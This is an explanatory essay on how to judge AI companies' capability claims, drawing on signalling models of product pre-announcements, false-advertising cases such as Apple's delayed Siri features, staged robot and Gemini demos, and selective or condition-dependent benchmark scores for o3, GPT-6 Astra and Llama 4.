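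If there were only one cycle, the announcement would be worthless, because every firm wants buyers to wait. The same is true of the last cycle, when no later sales are at risk. In the first cycle, a firm with a good product simply says so. A firm with a weak one has to choose between more sales now and a better reputation later. It lies if

extra sales now × profit on a weak product > δ × extra sales later × expected later profit

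where the extra sales later are those it would gain by having been honest, and δ is how much the firm values later money compared with money now. The expected later profit per sale is higher for a firm with a high θ, because its next product is more likely to be good. A good reputation is therefore worth more to a better firm. This produces a cut-off. Firms above it admit that a product is weak, and firms below it always say that their product is good.

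A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how the cut-off works. Suppose a firm with a weak product gains 10 now by lying. If it tells the truth and its next product is good, it will earn an extra 40, and it values later money at 0.9 of money now. It lies if

10 > 0.9 × θ × 40

which puts the cut-off at 10/36, or about 0.28. A firm with a 20% chance of a good next product expects to lose 7.2 by lying and does so. A firm with a 50% chance expects to lose 18 and tells the truth. If the gain from lying rose to 30, the cut-off would be about 0.83, and above 36 every firm with a weak product would lie. This version leaves out the profit on weak products in the next cycle, and it fixes the rewards of honesty in advance. In the full model those rewards depend on what buyers infer, which in turn depends on the cut-off.

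The cut-off also determines how much an announcement should change a buyer's mind. Suppose θ is evenly spread between 0 and 1, so that half of all products are good. Every firm with a good product makes an announcement. With a cut-off of 0.28, about 48% of firms with a weak product also make one. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2, and an announcement should raise the buyer's estimate that the product is good from 50% to 68%.

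Buyers also use the current product to estimate the chance that the firm's next one will be good. If nobody made announcements, a weak product would lower that estimate from 50% to 33%. If the firm admitted the weakness in advance, the estimate is about 52%, because only better firms make such admissions. If it lied, the estimate falls to 13%. A laboratory that says its new model is a disappointment may therefore be showing confidence in its next one.

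Choi and his colleagues prove that buyers are better off on average when firms can make announcements, even though some are false. Buyers who know that weak firms lie can discount the announcements and still use them to decide whether to wait. They can also tell better firms from worse ones afterwards. Announcements can raise or lower the firm's profit. The result depends on buyers understanding the firm's incentives, so it doesn't apply to someone who takes every announcement literally.

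The benefit to buyers was less certain in markets with network effects. *Strategic Product Pre-announcements in Markets with Network Effects* (2005), by the same three economists, analyses such a market with two types of firm and two buyers who arrive one after the other. Buyers in this model still benefit from announcements overall. They know that a new product is coming and are uncertain only about its quality, whereas early buyers in Farrell and Saloner's model could be stranded because they had bought the old product without knowing about the new one.

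Network effects also make honesty more attractive in this model. A firm with a weak product tells the truth if θ is at least

(1 − δ)/δ × 2v_L/(v_H + Δ − 2v_L)

where v_L and v_H are the extra amounts the firm can charge for a weak and a good product when buyers have waited, and Δ is the value to each buyer of having the other use the same product. With δ at 0.7, v_L at 10 and v_H at 30, raising Δ from 12 to 25 lowers the threshold from 0.39 to 0.24. If buyers don't wait for the next product, the firm has to cut its price to make up for the old product's network. A larger network effect makes that price cut bigger, so a reputation that persuades buyers to wait is worth more.

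Choi and his colleagues assume that buyers discover a product's quality soon after it arrives. Buyers can't easily check a promise as vague as "human-level reasoning", so concern for reputation does less to deter companies from making false promises of this kind. A company that badly needs money this year also has less reason to care what buyers will think of its next product, which makes it more like the firm in its last cycle.

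### Facts, forecasts and puffery in US law

The law can make a false claim expensive, but mainly when the claim states a fact. "Our product uses this model today" is true or false when someone says it. "The feature will arrive this year" is a forecast, which may turn out wrong even if the speaker believed it. US securities law gives companies considerable protection for forecasts, particularly when the forecasts come with meaningful warnings or when nobody can prove the speaker knew they were false. "The most exciting assistant ever" is puffery, praise so vague that courts don't expect a reasonable person to rely on it.

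US regulators have acted against companies over claims about what their AI was already doing. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. The SEC said Delphia had claimed to use AI and machine learning to analyse its clients' data for its investment decisions, when it had no such capability. The two firms paid a total of $400,000 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

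In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, announced a case against DoNotPay, a company that sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. A company can therefore get into trouble for making a performance claim without evidence, even if nobody has measured how far the claim falls short.

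### Apple's delayed Siri features

The dispute over Apple's voice assistant, Siri, involves both a forecast and an alleged misstatement of fact. In June 2024 Apple previewed versions of Siri that would draw on a user's personal context and understand what was on the screen. MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026) reports that the features were due in iOS 18, that year's iPhone software, and that Apple promoted them when it launched the iPhone 16. Fortune (2026) reports that Apple delayed them in March 2025 and withdrew ads that had run for several months.

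Buyers sued that month. Their lawyers' *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) summarises the allegation that Apple showed the features as fully working before they existed. Apple replied that it had already delivered nearly two dozen other AI features and had said from the outset that the features would arrive over time. The buyers also cited the National Advertising Division, an advertising watchdog, which found that Apple's phrase "available now", applied to its whole set of AI features, implied that the new Siri was available at launch. That phrase was riskier for Apple than the preview because it described the present.

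In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle the class action, without admitting wrongdoing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave preliminary approval in July and made no finding on the merits (*Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026) reports that the final approval hearing is set for 24 February 2027. In November 2026 the lawyers expected claimants to receive at least $61 for each eligible phone. By then Apple was shipping a product called Siri AI, more than two years after the preview.

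South Korea's National Pension Service is leading a separate investor case, according to AppleInsider. The investors accuse Apple of misleading them about how ready the features were. In February 2026 Apple asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that there was no proof it knew in June 2024 that the features would take longer than expected, according to a Reuters report quoted by 9to5Mac. By August 2026 both sides had finished filing their arguments on that request, according to the law firm Kessler Topaz.

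The settlement with buyers covers about 37 million phones, so it costs Apple less than $7 per phone. Suppose Apple made a profit of $300 on each phone, an invented figure. The settlement would then cancel the gain from the Siri advertisements if they led to about 2% of those sales. If they led to more, the campaign would have been profitable even after the settlement, leaving aside the other lawsuits and the damage to Apple's reputation. As in the model by Bayus and his colleagues, a penalty has to be large compared with the gain to deter false announcements.

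Even a very large penalty does little to prevent an honest mistake, because a company that believes its schedule doesn't expect to be penalized. In June 2024, a reader could reasonably have thought that Apple had too much to lose to invent the features. That didn't mean they would arrive on time, because Apple's engineers could have been wrong about the schedule.

### Ranking what companies do

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study of how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI credible, groups costly signals into four types by how the sender incurs the cost.

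- A sender ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that will cost it something to abandon, such as a promise to release a model by a certain date.
- Sunk costs are ones that the sender pays at the start and can't recover, such as the cost of a launch event.
- Instalment costs continue over time, such as the cost of keeping a free service running for years.
- Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can recover them through what it does later. A data centre is an example if the company goes on to sell enough computing to pay for it.

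These types describe when a company pays. Spence's condition is a separate test of whether a weak company would pay more than a strong one. A launch event costs weak and strong companies the same. A data centre may eventually cost a weak company more, because fewer customers will help pay for it. The table ranks six common acts by how much their cost depends on what the model can do.

| Act | How far the cost depends on ability | What weakens the evidence |
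|---|---|---|
| Performance guarantee | Very far: the company pays when the model misses an agreed standard | The contract may define failure narrowly or cap the payment |
| Public access | Far: users soon find and publicise failures | It tests only the released model, on tasks that users try |
| Downloadable weights | Far: anyone can test a copy that the company can't change or take back | A strong laboratory gives up more revenue than a weak one |
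| Low prices | Somewhat: an inefficient model loses money with every use | Rich backers can cover the losses, and a cheap model may be poor |
| Large spending | A little: a weak laboratory is less likely to earn the money back | Both pay the same bill, often with investors' money |
| Executives' statements | Hardly at all, unless they are specific enough to prove false | Vague claims and sincere forecasts carry little penalty |

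A guarantee ranks first because the company pays as a direct result of failure. Suppose a company promises to refund $100,000 if its model fails an agreed test, and expects to earn $30,000 from the contract before any refund. A capable company with a 5% chance of failing can afford the promise because it expects to pay $5,000, while a weak one with a 60% chance expects to pay $60,000, more than it would earn. But guarantees need a measurable standard, and Choi and his colleagues leave such contracts out of their model because it can be hard to describe a new product's features precisely in advance.

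Downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are excellent evidence about the model because anyone can run it. But a company that publishes them may lose customers who would have paid for access. That loss is greatest for the company with the best model, which is the reverse of what Spence's condition requires. So a company's refusal to publish weights is poor evidence that its model is weak.

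Low prices are better evidence of efficiency than of intelligence. Spence notes that a signal may be informative for some kinds of job and not for others, because its cost may be related to one ability but not another. A company that keeps its prices low for a year probably either has low running costs or is willing to lose money, and its model could be excellent or mediocre.

The ranking applies to individual claims, and one announcement may contain several. Fabricating the cryptographic discovery of December 2026 would have been reckless for Anthropic and OpenAI, because government specialists could have exposed it. Their assurance that the discovery posed no immediate threat was much less risky, because it was partly a forecast and few outsiders can disprove it while the details stay secret.

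## Separating a staged demo from dependable performance

A video of a robot folding a shirt can be genuine and still be poor evidence that the robot will fold the next one. The company may have filmed forty failures first, cut out the pauses, or had an employee control the robot from another room. It can do all this without making a false statement, so penalties for lying don't protect viewers much, and they have to find out how the company got the robot to succeed.

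### What the producer controls

| What the producer chooses | What a viewer should ask |
|---|---|
| The task | Did an outsider pick it, or did the company pick one that it knew would work? |
| The number of takes | How many attempts did the company make, and what happened in the others? |
| The editing | Is the footage continuous and at normal speed? |
| Human help | Did anyone steer the system, give it hints or step in when it went wrong? |
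| The setting | Did the company arrange the room, add outside cameras or plan the route? |
| The definition of success | What counts as a failure, and did the company decide that beforehand? |

Companies sometimes answer these questions in small print. Gizmodo describes a video of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, in which small notes in the upper corner show that Tesla had sped up the footage two, eight and even ten times. At normal speed the robot still worked, but it looked less impressive.

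A demo that relies on human help can still be useful evidence, but the help changes what it is evidence of. Hizook, a robotics site, cites a video of the PR1, an early Stanford robot, in which people operated the robot remotely throughout. The video was good evidence of what the robot's hardware could do, but no evidence that software could control it.

### Three staged demos

On 6 December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which Gemini seemed to talk with a person about whatever they put in front of a camera. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, it recognised drawings, interpreted gestures, created games and spotted a sleight-of-hand trick. Google told the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson that its staff had given the model still frames from the footage and typed their prompts. Deseret News (2023) quotes her conclusion that the voice in the video was reading those prompts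 aloud.

In *How it's Made*, a Google blog post from the day of the launch, Chen (2023) explained some of the prompting. Given only a photograph of a fist, Gemini answered that someone was knocking on a wooden door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors when given all three hand positions together and a hint that they were part of a game. For a trick with a ball and three shuffled cups, the prompt described the starting positions in words and included two worked examples. Chen added that Gemini wouldn't always get this trick right.

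The video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout". Google disclosed the reduced delays and shortened answers in the description, below the "more" button. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video as "completely real" (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). In September 2024, after an inquiry by the National Advertising Division, the watchdog in the Siri case, Google agreed to remove the standalone video from search results. The division did not review the claims on their merits (BBB National Programs, 2024, *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video*).

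Hsiao's defence works if the claim was that Gemini could produce such answers from such images, but most viewers would have taken the video to mean that Gemini could follow live speech and movement without hints. The critic Gary Marcus sensibly judged the model separately from the video. In *The truth about Google’s amazing new demo*, he called such videos "almost never the true story" but still expected Gemini to be roughly as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

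Tesla's methods took more than six years to become public, compared with days for Google's. In October 2016, the company released a video of a Model X apparently driving itself, with a caption saying the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Chief executive Elon Musk shared it as proof that the car could drive through city streets and find a parking space with "no human input at all", according to This Is Tucson.

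In July 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Claims Journal (2023) reported that he said the system could not do some of what the video showed, such as stopping at a red light and accelerating at a green one. According to Boing Boing (2023), the car had followed a predetermined route and human drivers had intervened. The testimony became public in January 2023.

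Elluswamy said the intent was not to "accurately portray what was available for customers in 2016", as quoted in Newser's *Engineer Says Tesla Self-Driving Video Was Staged* (2023). By his account, the video was closer to a forecast, like Apple's preview of Siri. But its caption, "The car is driving itself", was a statement about the present.

In October 2024 Tesla showed its Optimus robots to guests at an event near Los Angeles. According to PC Gamer, Musk told them Optimus was "not a canned video" and that the robots would walk among them and serve drinks. A live event rules out editing and retakes, but not hidden help. A few days later Bloomberg's *Tesla Optimus Bots Were Remotely Operated at Cybercab Event* (2024) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that employees had remotely overseen many of the robots' interactions with guests. The robots did walk without outside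 control.

Tesla had not advertised the arrangement, though an employee speaking through at least one robot admitted that it was being "assisted by a human", according to Fortune (2025). A year later, Musk wrote that a video of Optimus practising martial arts showed "AI, not tele-operated" movement. That may be true, but viewers could not check it, and the 2024 event had given them reason to want more than his word.

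### The arithmetic of hidden takes

A company can also mislead viewers without any hidden help, simply by filming until the system succeeds. If each take succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n takes is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A system that succeeds 20% of the time has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of producing at least one good clip in ten takes. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has a 90% chance of producing one in a single take. Someone who sees one successful clip and doesn't know how many takes it needed can't tell these systems apart, because both were almost equally likely to produce it.

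Even a less reliable system can produce a good clip if the developer records enough takes. A system that succeeds 5% of the time needs 45 takes for a 90% chance of a good clip. One that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 230, which would fit into an eight-hour day at two minutes each.

The inference changes if the company reports every take. A success is 4.5 times as likely from the 90% system as from the 20% one (0.9/0.2), and a failure is 8 times as likely from the 20% system (0.8/0.1). A viewer who starts with even odds can multiply the odds in favor of the 90% system by 4.5 for each success and divide them by 8 for each failure.

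| What the viewer learns | Odds that it is the 90% system |
|---|---|
| One success, with up to ten takes hidden | About 1 to 1 |
| One success in the only take | 4.5 to 1 |
| Nine successes in ten takes | About 95,000 to 1 |
| Two successes in ten takes | About 1 to 830,000 |

The last two results are so lopsided because the systems being compared are very different. Nine successes in ten would barely distinguish a 90% system from an 80% one, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. The calculation also depends on an honest count of takes. A company could leave out failed takes by calling them rehearsals, so it helps if the company announces the number of takes beforehand or performs the demo in public.

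In demos of long tasks, cuts can mislead viewers more than discarded takes. Suppose a robot has to complete 20 steps to make breakfast and gets each one right 20% of the time. It would almost never complete all 20 in a row, however long the company filmed. But if the company films each step separately and joins the successes, it needs only about 100 attempts at single steps on average. A robot that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete an uncut run about 12% of the time, so a few hours of filming would probably be enough to capture one. A long continuous clip is therefore fairly good evidence that the robot does each step reliably, even if the company discarded some takes.

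### Trying to prove a demo real

Viewers can also be too suspicious. In November 2025 the Chinese carmaker XPeng unveiled a humanoid robot called IRON, which walked so naturally that people in the audience thought it was a woman in a suit. Within 24 hours, an engineer cut open its leg in front of reporters to show the wires and metal frame inside (newmobility.news, *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage*, 2025). Some people online then claimed that the suit contained a person with a prosthetic leg (Dao Insights, *Chinese company creates humanoid robot so lifelike*).

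The exposed leg was strong evidence against a performer in a suit, but it couldn't show whether someone was controlling the robot remotely or how often it fell. The Standard reported that IRON fell early in 2026 at its first public appearance in a Shenzhen shopping mall, and that staff had to carry it away because it couldn't get up. According to TechNode (2026), an XPeng vice president said the fall had eased suspicions that a human was operating the robot. That is a reasonable claim, since XPeng probably wouldn't have chosen to show that failure, but the fall also made the robot look less dependable.

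In May 2026 the American company Figure AI tried to prove its humanoid robots' endurance by livestreaming them taking turns to pick up packages, find the barcodes and place them face down on a conveyor belt. Figure had planned to run the test for eight hours, but after nearly 40 hours the robots had sorted almost 50,000 packages, as Jungco (2026) reported in *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. They reached nearly 250,000 packages in 200 hours without a hardware failure, according to Human Progress. These totals come from the company, but they are at least consistent with each other, since both average about 2.9 seconds per package.

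A continuous live broadcast makes it hard to hide failures or join good takes together. It doesn't rule out remote control, which some viewers suspected after one of Figure's package-sorting robots touched its head as if adjusting a virtual-reality headset. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* expresses doubt about remote control and says Figure had no reason to lie. Figure does have a motive, because it wants to sell autonomous robots, though a robot touching its head is weak evidence of a human operator. A better test would be to let an outsider disconnect the robots from the network, since their software supposedly runs on board.

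The result also depends on what counts as a failure, since a claim of "no hardware failure" can be true even if the robots make mistakes or do only part of the job. The roboticist Ayanna Howard pointed out that the robots placed some packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and knocked one off the belt, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. She also noted that they were doing only a small part of the work of a real logistics centre.

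Even as a test of hardware, 200 hours is short by industrial standards. Robots that broke down at random every 67 hours on average would still have about a 5% chance of running for 200 hours without a breakdown. The livestream is good evidence that the robots don't fail every few hours, but it can't show that they would run for months.

### Right once and right every time

Language models have the same gap between occasional and dependable success. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They arranged the questions in families of four close variants and asked each question repeatedly.

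*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the question variants in a family. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%.

The exam also shows how little one success reveals. Among 12 representative models, scores ranged from 98.5% to 100% when a single success in several tries was enough, but from 18.6% to 92.4% when every answer had to be right. A company that showed the best of several tries could have made the weakest of these models look almost as good as the strongest.

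The models' mistakes probably cluster on particular questions rather than occurring at random. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each answer would get eight in a row right only 78% of the time, and the exam requires at least eight for each family. The best models did better than this. Clustering gives a company more control over a demo, because it can find tasks on which its model hardly ever fails and avoid similar ones on which it often does. Repeating the same demo ten times would not reveal the problem, so a viewer would learn more by changing the task slightly.

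Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, and they chose failures that would look absurd to a person. These scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, so a user who works only with text might see fewer mistakes.

### When one success is enough

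For some claims, failed attempts don't matter. A mathematical proof is correct even if the model failed 99 times before finding it, and a working exploit demonstrates a software flaw even if many others failed. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem and each attempt costs $50, a proof will take 100 attempts and cost $5,000 on average, which is cheap for an important result.

That calculation assumes that checking each attempt by computer takes almost no time or money. If a mathematician needed a day to find the error in each failed proof, the same success would take more than three months of expert work. One success is enough when people can easily tell it from the failures. Attackers looking for software flaws often can, so someone assessing whether a model is dangerous should pay attention to its best attempts, even if they are rare.

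Passengers can't discard a failed trip. If a car makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 1,000, someone who takes two trips a day has about an even chance of experiencing at least one within a year. Even without the staging, Tesla's 2016 video would therefore have been the wrong kind of evidence that the car could drive itself. A relevant test would count every intervention over many trips, on routes Tesla had not chosen.

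Office work falls in between, depending on how easily someone can check it. An assistant that processes 500 invoices a day with 98% accuracy will get about ten wrong. If nobody knows which ten, an employee may have to check all 500, and the assistant saves little time. If the accounting software catches any total that doesn't match the order, the employee has only a few to correct. A buyer watching a demo should ask how many mistakes the assistant made and how the company would find them.

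## Correcting a benchmark score for selection and test conditions

A benchmark score avoids a demo's worst weakness because it counts successes over many tasks instead of showing one. But the company still sets the test conditions, such as the model version and the computing budget, and decides which result to publish. One model can therefore have several accurate scores on the same benchmark. Anyone comparing two models' scores has to make sure the difference comes from the models.

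### Two scores for o3

In December 2024 OpenAI introduced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had tested it on FrontierMath, which the research group Epoch AI compiled from unpublished mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours. According to BusinessGhana, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said on a livestream that every other model scored below 2% and that o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on an answer.

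OpenAI released o3 the following April. On 18 April, Epoch published its own results, in which the released model solved only about 10% of the problems (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score close to Epoch's, but Chen had talked about the higher one.

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI and Epoch tested different models. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said that the company had optimised the released o3 to be cheaper and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology. That may have made it somewhat worse at mathematics.

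The computing budget probably differed too. Chen had described his settings as aggressive, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists extra computing among the possible reasons for the gap. Epoch limits how many tokens, or pieces of text, a model may use on each problem. It raised that limit tenfold in November 2025, to a million, because models were reaching it more often. A limit can lower a score, though Epoch doesn't report how often this happened to o3.

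OpenAI may also have used a better scaffold, the software that lets a model run code, check its work and try again. Epoch's scaffold let models run Python, so the ability to write programs can't alone explain OpenAI's advantage. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out a similar gap for a smaller model, o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's. Two gaps in the same direction suggest a consistent difference in how OpenAI ran the benchmark, rather than one lucky run.

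Finally, OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. If the later set included the original 180, the change of problems can explain less than two-thirds of the gap between o3's scores of 25% and 10%. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. Even if o3 had failed all 110 new problems, those 45 would have given it 15.5% on the larger set.

OpenAI didn't publish enough detail to show how much of the rest was due to the model, the computing or the scaffold. The 25% could be accurate under any of these explanations. In December it was reasonable evidence of what OpenAI could achieve with a large budget, but poor evidence of what customers would get in April.

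### OpenAI's access to the questions

OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems, although many people trusted the benchmark because they thought no AI company did. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong forum post, pointed out that the first four versions of Epoch's paper hadn't mentioned OpenAI. The fifth, which thanked OpenAI for its support, appeared on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3.

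Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then described the arrangement. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. It had access to the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing as a held-out test. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it.

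In a comment on the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised for the secrecy and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Other commenters replied that a company could benefit without training on them, by running dozens of experimental models on the problems and keeping the designs that did best. Its research choices would then gradually come to suit the test. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI's 25% score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test.

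Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". The Decoder said that the secrecy was wrong but did not in itself undermine the benchmark's quality. Later evidence favours The Decoder's view. Epoch added a harder set of problems, Tier 4, and withheld 20 of its 48 private problems from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 at least once, including five of the 20 that OpenAI hadn't seen.

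GPT-5 Pro therefore solved 25% of the problems that were new to OpenAI and 11% of those OpenAI had access to. If access had given OpenAI a large advantage, GPT-5 Pro should have done better on the second group. Eight problems are too few to rule out a small advantage, and the result may not apply to o3. But the different model and the larger budget explain o3's 25% score better than OpenAI's access does. The failure to disclose the arrangement from the start mostly damaged trust, because outsiders had to wait for this evidence.

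### What extra computing bought on ARC-AGI

OpenAI had also shown o3's results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. This comparison is cleaner because the benchmark's owner, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, tested both the preview and the released model. The foundation published the preview's scores in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and the released model's in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

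| Model and setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| Preview, with 172 times the computing | 87.5% |
| Preview, within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit | 75.7% |
| Released o3, medium reasoning | 53% |
| Released o3, low reasoning | 41% |

OpenAI confirmed that the preview and the released o3 were different models, and that the preview had used more computing than the released product offered. It also said that the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but that the released o3 had not been trained directly on the puzzles. Training on the puzzles may have given the preview an advantage, though it was not cheating, because ARC Prize publishes training puzzles so that models can learn the format.

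The number of points gained from a given amount of extra computing varies. The preview gained about 12 points from 172 times as much computing. The released model gained the same amount when it was switched from low to medium reasoning, which roughly doubled the cost per task on the harder ARC-AGI-2. A footnote that mentions "more computing" is therefore of little use unless it gives the amount and the score without the extra computing.

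ARC Prize also tested the released o3 at its highest reasoning setting. The model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those answers, or about 30, were correct. Although 82% is close to the preview's best score, the released model's score on all 100 puzzles could have been anywhere from 30%, if it had failed all the missing ones, to 93%, if it had solved them all. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because too many answers were missing. It also found that earlier answers were more often correct, which suggests that the missing puzzles were harder.

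### The software around the model

The same issue returned in 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, in which models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. This time OpenAI argued that the official test made its models look worse than they were. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness, another word for scaffold, threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the conversation became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

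The complaint is reasonable, since OpenAI's own products keep this information. ARC Prize reasonably answers that a minimal harness tests every company's model under the same conditions. It tested GPT-6 Astra both ways in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features. With those features, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off, far more than it scored at maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

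OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's score of 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and mentioned in a footnote that Astra had used a special harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard harness and admitted that the site's own launch coverage had repeated the comparison. Under the same conditions, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement. The 99.9% is useful to customers who will use OpenAI's features, but it shouldn't be compared with Sol's 7.8%.

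### FrontierMath in late 2026

By late 2026, the best models had solved nearly all of the FrontierMath problems. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest group. The difference between that score and o3's 25% doesn't measure two years of progress, because the questions had changed. OpenAI tested o3 before Tier 4 existed, and Epoch later found that many of its own problems were faulty.

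Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch found errors in 42% of the benchmark's 350 problems, and in June 2026 corrected 135 of them and removed the other 12. The corrections raised every model's score but left the rankings similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). On the corrected version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on Tier 4. Models had improved greatly since o3, but nobody can calculate exactly how much from the original scores.

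Tier 4 is also small, with 43 problems, two of them public. Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private ones. The test's small size helps explain a minor scandal at Astra's launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that the score of a rival model, Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was at 83% the next day. On a test of 41 problems, the initial drop of about ten points means four fewer correct answers. A later version of OpenAI's page shows 87.8% again.

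Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a different kind of replacement, a set of 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August. A model has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. There are no solutions to leak, and a computer can check the proofs.

### Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena

The o3 scores differed mainly because the test conditions differed. Llama 4, a family of models that Meta released in April 2025, also raised the problem of a company picking its best result from many. Meta advertised a score of 1417 for one of the models, Maverick, on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. A statistical model converts the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

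That score put Maverick second on the leaderboard, but it belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd, scoring well over 100 points lower. LMArena, which runs the website, said Meta should have been clearer that the experimental model was customised, and LMArena then tightened its rules. Forlini reports that Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

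*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of data on two million Arena votes, found that the advertised model was one of many. It identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested before the launch, compared with 10 from Google between January and March. A company could test several versions anonymously and publish only the score of the one it preferred. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller company whose models also competed on the Arena, and they disclosed this conflict of interest.

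Researchers directly tested the advantage of entering a model more than once by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. A company that published only the higher score in each pair would have gained several places.

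Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 30% combined. Companies could use this data to train their models for the kind of prompt Arena visitors write. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that resembles the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

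LMArena rejected much of this, saying that any company could submit as many models as it liked and that open models accounted for roughly 40% of the data. The dispute over the second point is mostly about definitions, because Singh and colleagues counted models with downloadable weights separately from fully open-source ones, and the two shares add up to 39%. LMArena also argued that a company that picks the best of several different models has found a better model, just as a basketball team that picks its best shooter has found a good shooter. It added that any lucky advantage would fade as visitors voted on the model after its release. The strength of these replies depends on how much of a winning score is luck.

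### How much the best of several scores exaggerates

Suppose a company tests n versions that are all equally good. Each score equals the true value plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma), and the errors are independent. The company publishes the highest score. On average,

highest score = true value + m × σ

where m depends only on the number of versions.

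| Versions tested | m |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Most of the exaggeration comes from the first few versions. Going from one version to ten adds 1.54σ, while going from ten to 100 adds less than 1σ.

The experiment with identical Cohere models gives a realistic value for σ. The margins of error on the two scores were about 21 points each way. If those are the usual 95% margins, σ is about 11 points, and identical models could easily score 17 points apart by chance. A company with 27 equally good versions, each with a true score of 1300, should then expect a best score of about 1322. Someone who knows about the 27 versions can subtract about 22 points from the best score.

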